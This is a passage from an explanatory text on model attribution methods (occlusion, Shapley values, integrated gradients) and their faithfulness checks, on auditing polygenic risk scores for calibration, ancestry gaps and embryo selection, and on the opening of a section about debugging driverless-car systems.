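Models A, B and C make identical predictions whenever the two thermometers agree. When both read 1, all three models predict 10, but with a baseline of zero, occlusion and Shapley values both score the thermometers 10 and 0 in model A, 5 and 5 in model B, and 20 and −10 in model C. Tests on real readings can't show which model is better, because all three are equally accurate. They belong to the same Rashomon set, and training could produce any of them.

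The scores are correct for each model, and an engineer could use them to work out what happens if a thermometer fails. If the first thermometer fails and reads zero while the second still reads 1, model A predicts 0, model B predicts 5 and model C predicts −10. But model A's scores do not mean that the second thermometer contains no information, since a new model trained on that thermometer alone would do just as well. Scoring the pair as a single input avoids this problem, because the pair scores 10 in all three models.

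Environmental data often contain inputs that are nearly copies of one another, though exact copies are rare. Neighbouring squares on a temperature map have similar values, and so do neighbouring colour bands in a satellite image.

### Rankings that agree with agronomy

An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it sensible, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. Crop researchers often check plausibility and then draw conclusions about faithfulness, or about the real world.

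Khidirova and Karakuş (2026), in *UniCrop*, trained models to predict rice yields in 557 fields from 15 inputs. SHAP scores for their best single model linked high yields to humid air and stable night temperatures, and low yields to extreme heat. Because these links fit what agronomists know about rice, they concluded that the inputs capture "meaningful environmental drivers rather than spurious correlations". However, the scores cannot rule out spurious correlations. If the best-run farms happen to be in the most humid district, a model could use humidity to identify the district, and humidity would get the same high score. The researchers tested on randomly shuffled fields, so a model that had learned to identify districts would still have done well.

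Experts can also find opposite rankings plausible. Pandey, Tewari and Laskar (2026), in *AgroSense 2.0*, used SHAP to explain a model that recommends one of 22 crops. In their summary, they name potassium and temperature as the main drivers for coffee and say this agrees with agronomic knowledge. In their results table, however, both score 0.00 for coffee, while humidity scores 0.62 and nitrogen 0.56, and they describe that as agronomically sensible too. They are more careful about apples, for which temperature scored zero although apple trees need cold winters. They suggest that the apple records covered too narrow a range of climates, and treat the result as a fact about the dataset.

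Mello and colleagues call the SHAP analysis of their Brazilian soybean forecasts "purely diagnostic" and warn readers not to take it as evidence of what causes high yields.

A plausible explanation can even accompany a wrong answer. The four-field crop model from the first section mistakes winter barley for wheat. It gives a score of 1 to a barley field with greenness of 0.75 in May and 0.25 in August, and 0.5 to a pasture with greenness of 0.5 in both months. Each month accounts for half of the difference. This explanation is faithful to the model, and an agronomist would find it plausible because both months' values fit a winter cereal.

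### Checks on faithfulness

Computer scientists began testing attribution methods systematically in the late 2010s. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recalculated the heatmaps. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful heatmap should have changed. Heatmaps from plain gradients did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the network at all.

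With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. The pattern of positive and negative scores was scrambled almost at once, but somebody judging the heatmaps by eye could have missed the change.

*Sanity Checks* became a standard reference, but its conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. The test can therefore show that a method ignores the model on a given task, but it is little help in choosing among the methods that pass.

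Another check removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much accuracy drops. However, a model can fail this test mainly because it has never seen inputs altered in this way, even when most of the information is still there. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on ImageNet by blanking out 90 percent of the pixels in each image at random. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on the blanked-out images reached 63.53 percent.

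The remove-and-retrain test removes the top-scoring pixels from every image and then retrains the model. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than picking pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or measuring their variance, did far better. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry heatmaps, so part of a method's good result may come from its blurriness.

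Retraining also changes the test from whether the finished model uses an input, which masking checks, to whether another model could do without it. In thermometer model A, the first thermometer determines the whole prediction, yet removing it and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the second takes its place. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant inputs has been removed.

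### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check an attribution method is to use it on a model of something whose workings are already known. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) generated a million artificial maps of sea temperature, each with 458 squares. They gave every square its own formula and added up the results, so they knew exactly how much each square contributed to the total. A network trained on these maps explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the total. They then measured the correlation between each method's attributions and the true contributions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Plain gradients averaged about 0 because they measure how sensitive the output is to each square, not how much the square contributed. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion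 averaged about 0.8.

When the total is a plain sum and each square adds nothing at its baseline, setting one square to the baseline removes exactly its contribution. Occlusion must therefore have fallen short of 1 because the network, despite its excellent predictions, had learned something slightly different from the true formula. Neighbouring squares in these maps have similar values, so the network could have shifted weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions, as in the thermometer models.

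Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, did a similar test on the Lorenz system, three equations that behave like a very simple chaotic atmosphere. Unlike the artificial sea maps, the Lorenz system has inputs that interact. Their network forecast it almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.9999. They worked out from the equations what attributions each kind of method should produce, and found that the methods fell into three groups: plain slopes, slopes weighted by the input, and methods with a baseline chosen by the user. Scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated because they measure different things. The network's attributions could also differ most from the physical ones where it forecast best, so good forecasts did not guarantee that it had learned the right relationships.

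### Ten satellite bands and two training runs

Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) combined these checks in *Illusion of Explainability* to find out which colour bands a crop map needs. The answer could affect which sensors a future satellite carries. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply ten bands for crop mapping, from visible blue to short-wave infrared. The researchers used 2,433 image patches from four regions of France, each imaged on 38 to 61 dates, and a network called U-TAE that labels every pixel with a crop. Most experiments used seven crops that the network already recognised well, including wheat, maize, rapeseed and barley.

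The researchers trained the network twice with the same code, settings and random seed. Some calculations on graphics processors do not repeat exactly, so the two runs ended with different weights. They were almost equally accurate, with Run A scoring 0.9131 and Run B 0.9137. For each crop, the score is the area that both the map and the reference give to that crop, divided by the area that either gives to it. The result is averaged over the crops, and a perfect score is 1.

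Next, they ranked the bands with occlusion, Shapley values and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over many real examples used as baselines. In the overall rankings, all three methods gave high scores to the near infrared, the short-wave infrared and the "red edge", the wavelengths just beyond visible red where healthy leaves start to reflect strongly. Remote-sensing experts would expect these bands to score highly.

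The methods agreed much less on individual crops. The table shows the average correlation between their rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows results for a network trained on ten uncorrelated mixtures of the ten bands instead of the bands themselves.

| Methods compared | Original bands | Uncorrelated mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 |
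| GradientSHAP and occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| GradientSHAP and Shapley | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Agreement rose so much after the conversion that Tahiliani and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to overlap between the bands rather than to the methods. Even within a single method, the top band could depend on how they combined results across crops. Averaging Run B's Shapley values ranked a red-edge band first, while averaging their absolute values ranked a near-infrared band first.

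The researchers then ran masking tests on the rankings, setting bands to zero one at a time from the highest-ranked down and tracking the probability the network gave to the correct crop. If a ranking is faithful, this probability should fall early, giving a low average over the whole sequence. For Run B, the average was 0.074 with the Shapley ranking and 0.079 with occlusion, compared with 0.245 for a random order. GradientSHAP, at 0.260, did no better than random. Zero-filling favours Shapley and occlusion, which also set bands to zero when they calculate scores, so the researchers repeated the test, replacing each band with the same band from another patch. The advantage over a random order shrank but remained (0.250 against 0.324 for Shapley). Run A's rankings also passed.

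So the Shapley rankings were both plausible and faithful by the usual standards. The last test was to train networks from scratch on only the five highest-ranked bands or only the five lowest. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Bands used for retraining | Run A's ranking | Run B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest | 0.8893 | 0.9053 |
| Five lowest | 0.9047 | 0.8982 |

For comparison, networks trained on all ten bands averaged 0.9106. The bottom-ranked bands outperformed the top-ranked ones in Run A, while the top-ranked bands did better in Run B, and both differences were statistically significant. The two top fives share four bands and differ only in the last, a short-wave infrared band in Run A and a red-edge band in Run B. Sorting Run A's scores by absolute size swapped one other band and again put the top five ahead, by 0.9014 to 0.8952, but that comparison used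 only three runs per group and the difference could be due to chance.

The likely reason is redundancy. The researchers measured it with the participation ratio, which uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the bands:

$$PR = \frac{(\sum \lambda)^2}{\sum \lambda^2}$$

The ratio is a rough count of independent signals. It is 1 for two exact copies of an input (eigenvalues 2 and 0) and 2 for two unrelated inputs (eigenvalues 1 and 1). For five bands its maximum is 5, but across all 252 possible sets of five it ranged from 1.35 to 2.62. Most sets therefore contain much the same information, and twenty more sets chosen at random mostly performed alike after retraining. The ratio did not predict which sets would do best, so it can help identify a ranking that may be unreliable but cannot replace the ranking.

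These results come from one network design and one dataset of French farmland, and the gaps are small. Run A's top five bands scored about 0.015 lower than its bottom five, while using a single band lowered the score by about 0.11. With all 18 crops, the top five scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the bottom five. A simpler model that processed one pixel at a time did better with Run A's top five than with its bottom five, so a band's usefulness also depends on the model that uses it. The study is therefore weak evidence that highly ranked bands are worse, but much better evidence that one model's ranking is an unreliable guide to which bands to keep, even after it has passed the usual checks.

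### What attribution is good for

People who use attributions to debug models can accept that rankings may change with retraining. An attribution describes one trained model, so if two equally accurate models work differently, their attributions should differ too. A careful analyst doesn't claim that a ranking will stay the same after retraining, so it shouldn't be judged by that test. The owner of a crop map also runs one particular model and needs to know what that model depends on.

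The main practical use of ranking inputs is to find where a model relies on the wrong cues. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models*, Arrighi, Zullich and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of a camera system for detecting food defects that might learn to rely on the lighting or the pattern of the conveyor belt. A heatmap could reveal this.

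FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog, performed well overall. In *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and Collins applied several attribution methods to it and had the results examined from a meteorological point of view. The network used some inputs related to how fog forms, but it also relied on patterns associated with the most common type of fog in its data to predict every type, which gave the developers a specific problem to fix. Overall accuracy could easily hide this problem, since most of the fog in the test would be of the common type.

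Such findings can be fragile. FogNet's inputs are strongly correlated, and the explanations could reverse depending on how the analyst grouped the inputs before scoring.

Finding a wrong cue is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a heatmap highlights the conveyor belt, an engineer can change the belt and see whether the prediction changes. But a ranking with no wrong cue near the top does not rule out that the model relies on one, because correlated inputs can split a wrong cue's score. Suppose ten identical inputs carry a wrong cue and together contribute 10 to a prediction, while a legitimate input contributes 3. Each copy may score only 1, so the legitimate input ranks first even though the wrong cue contributes more than three times as much.

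### A procedure for using attributions

Consider a subsidy office whose crop model has rejected several wheat claims from hill farms. The model uses satellite bands, altitude, slope and average temperature, and the office suspects that it has learned to associate wheat with low ground. (The example is invented.)

It helps to state the question before ranking inputs, because different questions need different evidence. An attribution can help to show whether altitude changed the model's label for a particular field. Finding out whether the model could do without altitude calls for retraining it without that input. Whether wheat grows badly at altitude is a question about plants, and answering it requires field data or trials.

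The office should use a typical wheat field from the same district as the baseline and state that choice next to the scores. A baseline of zero would compare the hill farm with a field at sea level, which may be far from the district. Since altitude, slope and temperature tend to vary together, the office should also score them as a group.

The office should apply at least two methods, with the same baseline, to several models trained in the same way. If two methods disagree about one model, they may be measuring different things or treating correlated inputs differently. If equally accurate models disagree under one method, the data probably allow several solutions, and the office should not rely on a single ranking to decide which inputs to keep.

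The office can change a field's altitude in the model's input, adjust temperature to match, and leave the satellite bands alone. If the predicted label switches from wheat to pasture, the model is relying on terrain rather than on the crop. The office can then retrain the model without the three terrain inputs and compare the two versions on hill fields that inspectors have visited. Tahiliani and colleagues likewise recommend retraining on a few sets of bands, chosen from more than one model's ranking, before deciding which bands to use.

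The office might usefully report that altitude ranked first in three of five training runs and sixth in the other two, that the terrain group ranked first in all five, and that changing the terrain inputs reversed the label on 40 of 200 hill fields. A single bar chart with altitude at the top would hide most of these findings. The number of reversed labels matters most to a farmer whose claim the model has rejected, and it does not depend on any attribution method.

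## Auditing a genetic risk score

The weights of a polygenic score show how much each variant contributed, but not whether the total predicts one person's risk well. An auditor has to check how well the score ranks people, whether the risks derived from it are accurate, what it adds to what a doctor already knows, which people it works for, and how uncertain it is.

### From association study to score

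A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. Everybody inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. In an association study, researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't, one variant at a time, and estimate how much each extra copy multiplies the odds of disease. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10 percent risk means odds of 1 to 9. The logarithm of that multiplier is the variant's weight.

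These weights need correcting before anyone adds them up, because people inherit DNA in long stretches and neighbouring variants tend to occur together. If one variant adds 0.10 per copy and a neighbour with no effect of its own always accompanies it, the association study gives both a weight of 0.10, and a plain sum counts the effect twice. One remedy is to keep only the variant with the strongest association in each stretch. *Uncertainty of high-dimensional genetic data prediction with polygenic risk scores* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses another, which estimates all the weights jointly, using DNA from a separate group of people to work out which variants occur together. This method would give the two variants about 0.05 each.

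The score is then

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *x* is the number of copies of each variant and *w* its weight. Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08, and a man carries two copies of the first and one each of the others:

$$2(0.10) + 1(0.05) + 1(-0.08) = 0.17$$

His odds are e^0.17 = 1.19 times those of somebody with a score of zero. If a person with a score of zero has a 10 percent risk, his odds are 0.1317 instead of 0.1111, which is a risk of about 11.6 percent. *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults* compares eight real scores, which contain from 44 to 6,472,620 variants.

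An auditor can see every term in the sum, but each weight marks a stretch of DNA rather than a known cause. The first variant may have no effect itself and simply lie close to one that does. In *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) doubt that geneticists can trace most of these signals to a single variant, even with very large studies, because most of the predictive power comes from tiny effects. The sum also does not show the choices behind it, such as who took part in the association study and which population the laboratory used to turn a score into "top 5 percent".

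### Ranking, calibration and added value

Discrimination is how well a score separates people who will get a disease from those who won't. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* covers 926 scores for 310 diseases. It reports the share of future patients each score would flag if it also flagged 5 percent of everyone else. The median was 11 percent across all diseases and 12 percent for coronary artery disease.

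In a group of 1,000 people, roughly 50 would develop coronary disease within ten years at the background rate in that analysis. A typical score would flag 6 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950. About one in nine flagged people would therefore develop the disease, compared with one in twenty overall, but 44 of the 50 patients would not be flagged.

Supporters of the scores describe similar performance more favourably. Patel and Khera (2022), in *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*, write that newer scores identify up to 8 percent of the population as having triple the normal risk, and that family history and clinical risk factors alone would not identify these people. If everyone else has normal risk, that 8 percent accounts for about a fifth of future cases. A cheap and safe treatment could be well worth offering to this group, although most heart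 attacks would still happen among everyone else.

Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rate at which the disease occurs. If a laboratory tells 1,000 women that their ten-year risk is 10 percent, about 100 of them should develop the disease. If only 50 do, the predicted risk is double the actual rate, and a doctor who prescribes a drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 7.5 percent will give it to these women, whose average risk is 5 percent. A model with good discrimination, meaning that it ranks women well by risk, can still make this error, because doubling every risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. Assigning every woman the population average would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish women at high risk from those at low risk.

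Before an auditor can check the calibration of a percentile, someone must convert it into a risk using age, sex and the local rate of disease. The auditor then groups people by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with the share of its members who developed the disease. For a ten-year risk this takes ten years, unless a biobank (a store of DNA samples linked to health records) already holds samples from people whose later health is known. Many studies instead test whether a score picks out people who already have the disease, which is quicker but doesn't test how well the score predicts future disease.

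The score should also improve predictions based on the facts a doctor already has. Age alone separates future heart patients from others fairly well, and family history partly reflects the same genes as the score. Researchers usually measure the gain with the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier to compare credit models. The review *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease* reports a typical gain of 0.01 to 0.03 over clinical models. A gain of 0.02 means that adding the score to a clinical model lets it correctly rank two more out of every hundred pairs of one patient and one healthy person. The review calls this a strong statistical association without established clinical usefulness.

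That average may understate the score's value for young people. A thirty-year-old's blood pressure and cholesterol often look normal, but their DNA is already available, and Patel and Khera stress that a score can measure risk from birth. The gain also depends on the disease. Martin and colleagues, who criticise how scores perform across populations, noted in 2019 that scores already outperformed clinical models for breast cancer, prostate cancer and type 1 diabetes in people of European descent. An auditor should therefore ask how much the score adds for the relevant age and disease.

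### Ancestry and social circumstances

Martin and colleagues tested scores for 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, in UK Biobank, which holds data on about half a million people in Britain. They built the scores from European data and measured how much of the variation in each trait the scores explained. Compared with people of European ancestry, accuracy was on average 1.6 times lower in Hispanic or Latino Americans, 1.7 times lower in South Asians, 2.5 times lower in East Asians and 4.9 times lower in Africans. (Inside Precision Medicine, reporting on the published version, gives 4.5 for African ancestry.)

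They attribute the gap mainly to who takes part in association studies. About 79 percent of participants were of European descent in 2019, compared with 16 percent of the world's population, and *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* puts the European share at 95.2 percent in February 2023. A European study mostly finds variants that are common in Europeans. It may also give weight to a harmless marker that usually accompanies the causal variant in Europeans. The marker seldom accompanies that variant in West Africans, so it adds mostly noise to their scores. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated that these two mechanisms explain 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

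A genetic risk score's accuracy can vary a lot among people with the same continental label. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured each person's genetic distance from the people whose data produced the score's weights. They applied scores for 84 traits, trained on white British volunteers, to patients in Los Angeles. Estimated accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.95 between the two. Even among patients of European ancestry, it was 14 percent lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest. The most distant Europeans had about the same accuracy as the closest Hispanic or Latino patients, so a laboratory that reports one accuracy figure for each group will mislead some people in both.

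The scores themselves also changed with distance for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 of them, the score and the trait moved in opposite directions as distance increased. Someone may therefore be placed in a high percentile partly because of ancestry. Comparing people only with others of similar ancestry can correct the percentile, but it does not restore the lost accuracy.

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question how much genetic distance matters for individuals. They predicted 15 traits in 69,500 UK Biobank members and compared each prediction with the person's actual measurement. Genetic distance explained only 0.51 percent of the variation in squared error for height. An index of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did for most traits, and for 11 of the 15, errors grew steadily with deprivation.

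These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a score explains 20 percent of a trait's variation in people genetically close to the training data and 5 percent in people genetically far from it, with equal numbers of each. The average squared error is then 0.80 for the first group and 0.95 for the second, in units of the trait's total variance. But individual errors vary so much within each group that, if they follow a bell curve, group membership explains less than 0.4 percent of the variation in squared error. A fourfold loss of accuracy can therefore be almost invisible in the kind of statistic that Wang, Lin and colleagues report. Ding and colleagues estimated accuracy from a model that assumes variants have the same effects in everybody, and they call the result an upper limit. The finding about deprivation still means that an audit by ancestry alone is incomplete, because the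 same noise in individual errors affects both measures.

The pattern also depends on the trait and the measure. For white blood cell counts, accuracy dropped almost to zero a short genetic distance from the training data, perhaps because the genetics of immunity evolve quickly. For type 2 diabetes, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances, while the share of people with the disease whom the score flagged generally rose. A clinic that wants to miss as few patients as possible could therefore judge the score differently from one that wants few false alarms.

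More diverse data improve risk scores. In the Mexican study of 133,207 adults, scores built from several ancestries did better than those built mainly from Europeans. For the best of the eight scores, each standard deviation increase was associated with 29 percent higher odds of heart disease. But "African ancestry" is too broad a category for training or testing scores. According to *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, accuracy differs as much among people from different parts of Africa as among the continents outside it.

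### Conflicting scores for the same person

A laboratory usually reports a genetic risk score as a single number, but every weight in the score is an estimate with its own error. Fu and colleagues show that ignoring this error can make intervals around a person's score much too narrow. Suppose a woman's score is at the 95th percentile, and a properly calculated 90 percent interval extends one standard deviation above and below it. Her inherited risk could lie between the 74th percentile and above the 99th. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, such intervals were 1.8 times as wide for the tenth of people furthest from the training data as for the closest tenth.

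Comparing different scores for the same disease also shows the uncertainty. In *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024) calculated 48 scores for each of 171,095 Americans, about 10 percent of whom had the disease. Forty-six scores performed almost equally well across the whole group, yet 20 percent of the participants were in the top 5 percent of risk on at least one of these scores and in the bottom 5 percent on at least one other. Overall agreement was 0.373, on a scale where 1 means all the scores match and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The researchers found the same pattern in two other biobanks.

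The 20 percent figure depends partly on the number of scores, because 46 scores give each person many chances to land at both extremes. With only two or three scores, it would be far below 20 percent. If the 46 scores were unrelated, about 82 percent of people would land at both extremes. The agreement of 0.373 does not rise or fall with the number of scores, so it is the better guide to what happens when a patient gets a second test.

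Abramowitz and colleagues counted scores as performing almost equally well if their AUCs were within 0.02 of each other. That is a fairly wide range, since adding any score to a clinical model usually raises the AUC by only about that much. Some of the disagreement between scores may therefore come from weak ones that a careful doctor would not use. Even so, a woman whose laboratory put her in the top 5 percent could well get an unremarkable result from another laboratory, and the laboratories' accuracy figures would not show which result to believe. In Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024), the researchers advise doctors to use a score only alongside clinical and lifestyle factors.

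This is another example of the Rashomon effect. All 46 scores are readable, so reading their weights doesn't help determine which one is right for her.

### Neural networks that read DNA

An additive score gives each copy of a variant the same effect, regardless of the person's other variants. A neural network can learn that two variants matter only in combination. Whether this improves predictions depends on how common such combinations are. Martin and colleagues judged in 2019 that these combinations explain little of the variation in most complex traits.

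*Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes* (Muneeb, Ascher and colleagues, 2026) compared polygenic scores with neural networks and other machine-learning methods. The data came from 1,188 people who had shared their genetic test results and described their traits on the website openSNP. Polygenic scores did best for 53 of the 80 traits, and neural networks or other machine-learning methods did best for 27. In 41.2 percent of cases, the AUCs of the two approaches were within five percentage points of each other.

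The benchmark is little evidence of the best that either approach can do. For each trait, Muneeb and colleagues reported the settings that scored highest on the test data, which favours whichever approach is tried with more settings. They tried 2,025 combinations of tool and settings for polygenic scores and 763 combinations of model and variant set for the alternatives. The highest AUCs also came from the traits with the fewest people, including two perfect results that they attributed to small, unbalanced samples. They also calculated the polygenic weights from the same few volunteers, while a medical score would normally use data from hundreds of thousands of people. Their results do show that a network has no automatic advantage when data are scarce.

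Larger models may do better. Phenformer, which Träuble, Stuart and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models*, reads up to 88 million letters of DNA, almost 3 percent of the genome, and was trained on data from about 150,000 people. In a population of mixed ancestry, adding its predictions to existing polygenic scores improved them in 86.7 percent of the combinations of disease and scoring method, and raised the average AUC by up to 4.2 percent. Among people of non-European ancestry, the scores improved in 96.7 percent of combinations, and the average AUC rose by up to 11.19 percent. Phenformer is therefore a useful supplement to an additive score, but these results don't show that it could replace one. It can also point to cell types through which a variant may act, though Träuble and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses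 and not necessarily causes.

Integrated gradients is harder to apply to genotypes than to a temperature map. The method follows a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, but for each variant, many genetic networks use separate lists of learned numbers for zero, one and two copies, and have no list for 0.7 copies. The line therefore has to run between the learned lists, where it passes through combinations of numbers that did not occur in training.

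In November 2026, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse proposed a different method in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*. It links people in the training data who have similar genotypes, then finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient. It adds up each variant's effect on the prediction along the chain, so the variants' scores sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and the healthy person's. Each step from one person to the next still passes through artificial inputs but is much shorter.

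One study tested its method on a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. The network reached an AUC of 0.732, compared with 0.681 when its genetic part was replaced with one that only adds up the variants' separate effects, and 0.664 with scans alone. This suggests that the network used combinations of variants, but the study had only 217 participants and set aside a tenth of them for testing.

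The route greatly affected the explanation, and the straight line and the new method shared only 38 of their top 100 variants. Resetting the top-ranked variants one by one lowered the network's prediction faster with the new ranking than with integrated gradients. The prediction averaged 0.39 over the whole sequence with the new ranking and 0.48 with integrated gradients. It also averaged 0.39 when the variants were ranked by Shapley values calculated against real genotypes. The new rankings were more stable across training runs, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for integrated gradients.

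In the most informative test, Niwarthana and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. They combined real human DNA with an invented disease that depended on 30 chosen variants, some of them acting in pairs, and checked how well each method found the 30, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

| People in the training data | Cohort path | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Random order |
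|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

When the invented disease was purely additive, the new method had practically no advantage. With 200 people, close to the size of the Parkinson's study, every method missed most of the causal variants. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore treat their own Parkinson's ranking as weak evidence about any single variant. A patient given such a ranking could not tell from the ranking alone that the evidence was weak.

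### An assessment of a diabetes tool

Researchers at Seoul National University built XPRS, a tool that shows doctors which genes and variants contribute most to a patient's polygenic score for type 2 diabetes. It uses Shapley values. Because the score is a plain sum, each variant's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's number of copies and the average number. The tool's main contribution is to group these values by gene and display them.

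Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed XPRS in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*. Separate groups of specialists in medicine, technology, and ethics and law worked through scenarios of how doctors might use the tool, then matched the problems they found to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Most of the specialists came from outside the university, but the medical group included staff of the department that built XPRS, so this was only partly an outside audit.

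The medical group objected mainly that nobody had defined which decision the tool should support. A doctor might use it to order more glucose tests, to prescribe a drug or only to start a conversation, and each use needs different evidence. The developers had also not tested whether the tool helped doctors explain a score. A correct display of genes may still leave a patient more anxious or falsely reassured. The group wanted separate explanations for doctors and patients, shown alongside weight, diet and other risks that a patient can change.

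Other findings concerned the underlying score, whose data came from East Asian biobanks. Biobank volunteers may have better access to health care than ordinary patients. The technical group asked for a confidence level with every prediction, a warning when a patient is unlike the training data, and a plan for who would maintain the tool and stop its use if accuracy fell. It rated XPRS at 5 to 6 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, meaning it was not yet ready for clinical use.

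The assessors mostly identified missing evidence and did not measure accuracy or calibration themselves. Their approach is useful at an early stage, when the developers can easily change the design, but it would be a poor substitute for those measurements once a hospital wants to buy the tool.

### Reporting standards

An auditor can repeat those checks only if the developer reports enough detail. In 2021, a group of geneticists published the Polygenic Risk Score Reporting Standards. Under these standards, developers should describe the people in the training and test data, including their ancestry, how they chose the variants and weights, how well the score discriminates and is calibrated, and its intended use. Other researchers can download the weights from the Polygenic Score Catalog, the public database used in the comparison of 926 scores, and run a score on their own patients.

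A developer can meet such standards with a poor score, because they require disclosure but not a minimum performance. Because heart scores disagree, a patient's report could also include an uncertainty interval for that patient and the range of results from other scores of similar accuracy. Companies that keep their weights secret could still supply both. They could also let an outsider send them DNA data from people whose later health is known and compare the returned scores with the outcomes.

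### Choosing between embryos

Several companies now sell polygenic scores for embryos. After in vitro fertilisation, a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory calculates its scores, and the parents use them to decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. If the score concerns heart disease, sixty years may pass before anyone can compare the prediction with the outcome.

A simple calculation gives the likely benefit. Suppose a score raises the odds of a disease by 50 percent per standard deviation, and a couple has five embryos with an average risk of 10 percent. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is about 0.71 times that among strangers. The lowest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 of these smaller standard deviations below the couple's mean, or 0.82 on the population scale. Choosing that embryo multiplies the odds by 1.5^−0.82 = 0.72, which lowers the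 risk to 7.4 percent. The best score in the Mexican study, which raises the odds by 29 percent per standard deviation, would lower the risk only to 8.3 percent.

Providers can describe the first result as a 26 percent reduction in risk. They argue that couples already having fertility treatment must choose an embryo somehow, and that a weak prediction is better than choosing by appearance under a microscope. Parents with a serious disease in the family may start from a higher risk and gain more. Providers also think the decision belongs to the parents, who already make many choices that affect a child's health on much weaker evidence.

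Critics describe the same result as a 2.6-percentage-point reduction in risk, which means that about 38 couples would have to choose an embryo this way to prevent one case. They expect the real benefit to be smaller, because association studies partly pick up differences between families, such as income and diet, that do not distinguish siblings. An embryo with a low score for one disease may also have a high score for another. Critics also fear that parents will go through fertility treatment just to get a score, or will treat a small difference in risk as a verdict on the child.

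Disagreement between scores matters even more when choosing an embryo than it does for an adult patient, who can take a second test and change course. If two heart scores agree among siblings only as well as they did in the study by Abramowitz and colleagues, and that figure can be treated as a correlation, they would point to different embryos in 38 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

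Following children born after embryo selection will show very little about whether it helped any one family. A child who stays healthy might have done so without selection, and nobody will learn what would have happened to the embryos the parents did not choose. Researchers can get better evidence now from adult siblings in biobanks, by checking how often the sibling with the higher score is the one who developed the disease. A provider should be able to show this result for each disease and ancestry it serves. The result would still come from people born fifty or more years ago, whose diet, smoking and medical care differed from those of a child born next year.

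## Looking inside a driving network

When a driverless taxi brakes late for a pedestrian, its developers need to know whether it detected her late or detected her in time and planned badly. How easily they can find out depends on the driving system's design.

### Testing the stages

In a staged system, a detector outputs "pedestrian, 34 metres ahead", a predictor estimates where the pedestrian will be in two seconds, and a planner chooses a path. If the car stops late, an engineer can compare the detector's distance with the true one. The engineer can also replace the detector's output in the recording with the correct position and rerun the planner. If the planner now brakes in time, the detector caused the delay. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this kind of fault-finding the main advantage of staged systems, but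 add that hand-written rules can make a car overcautious and that each new kind of situation may need new rules.

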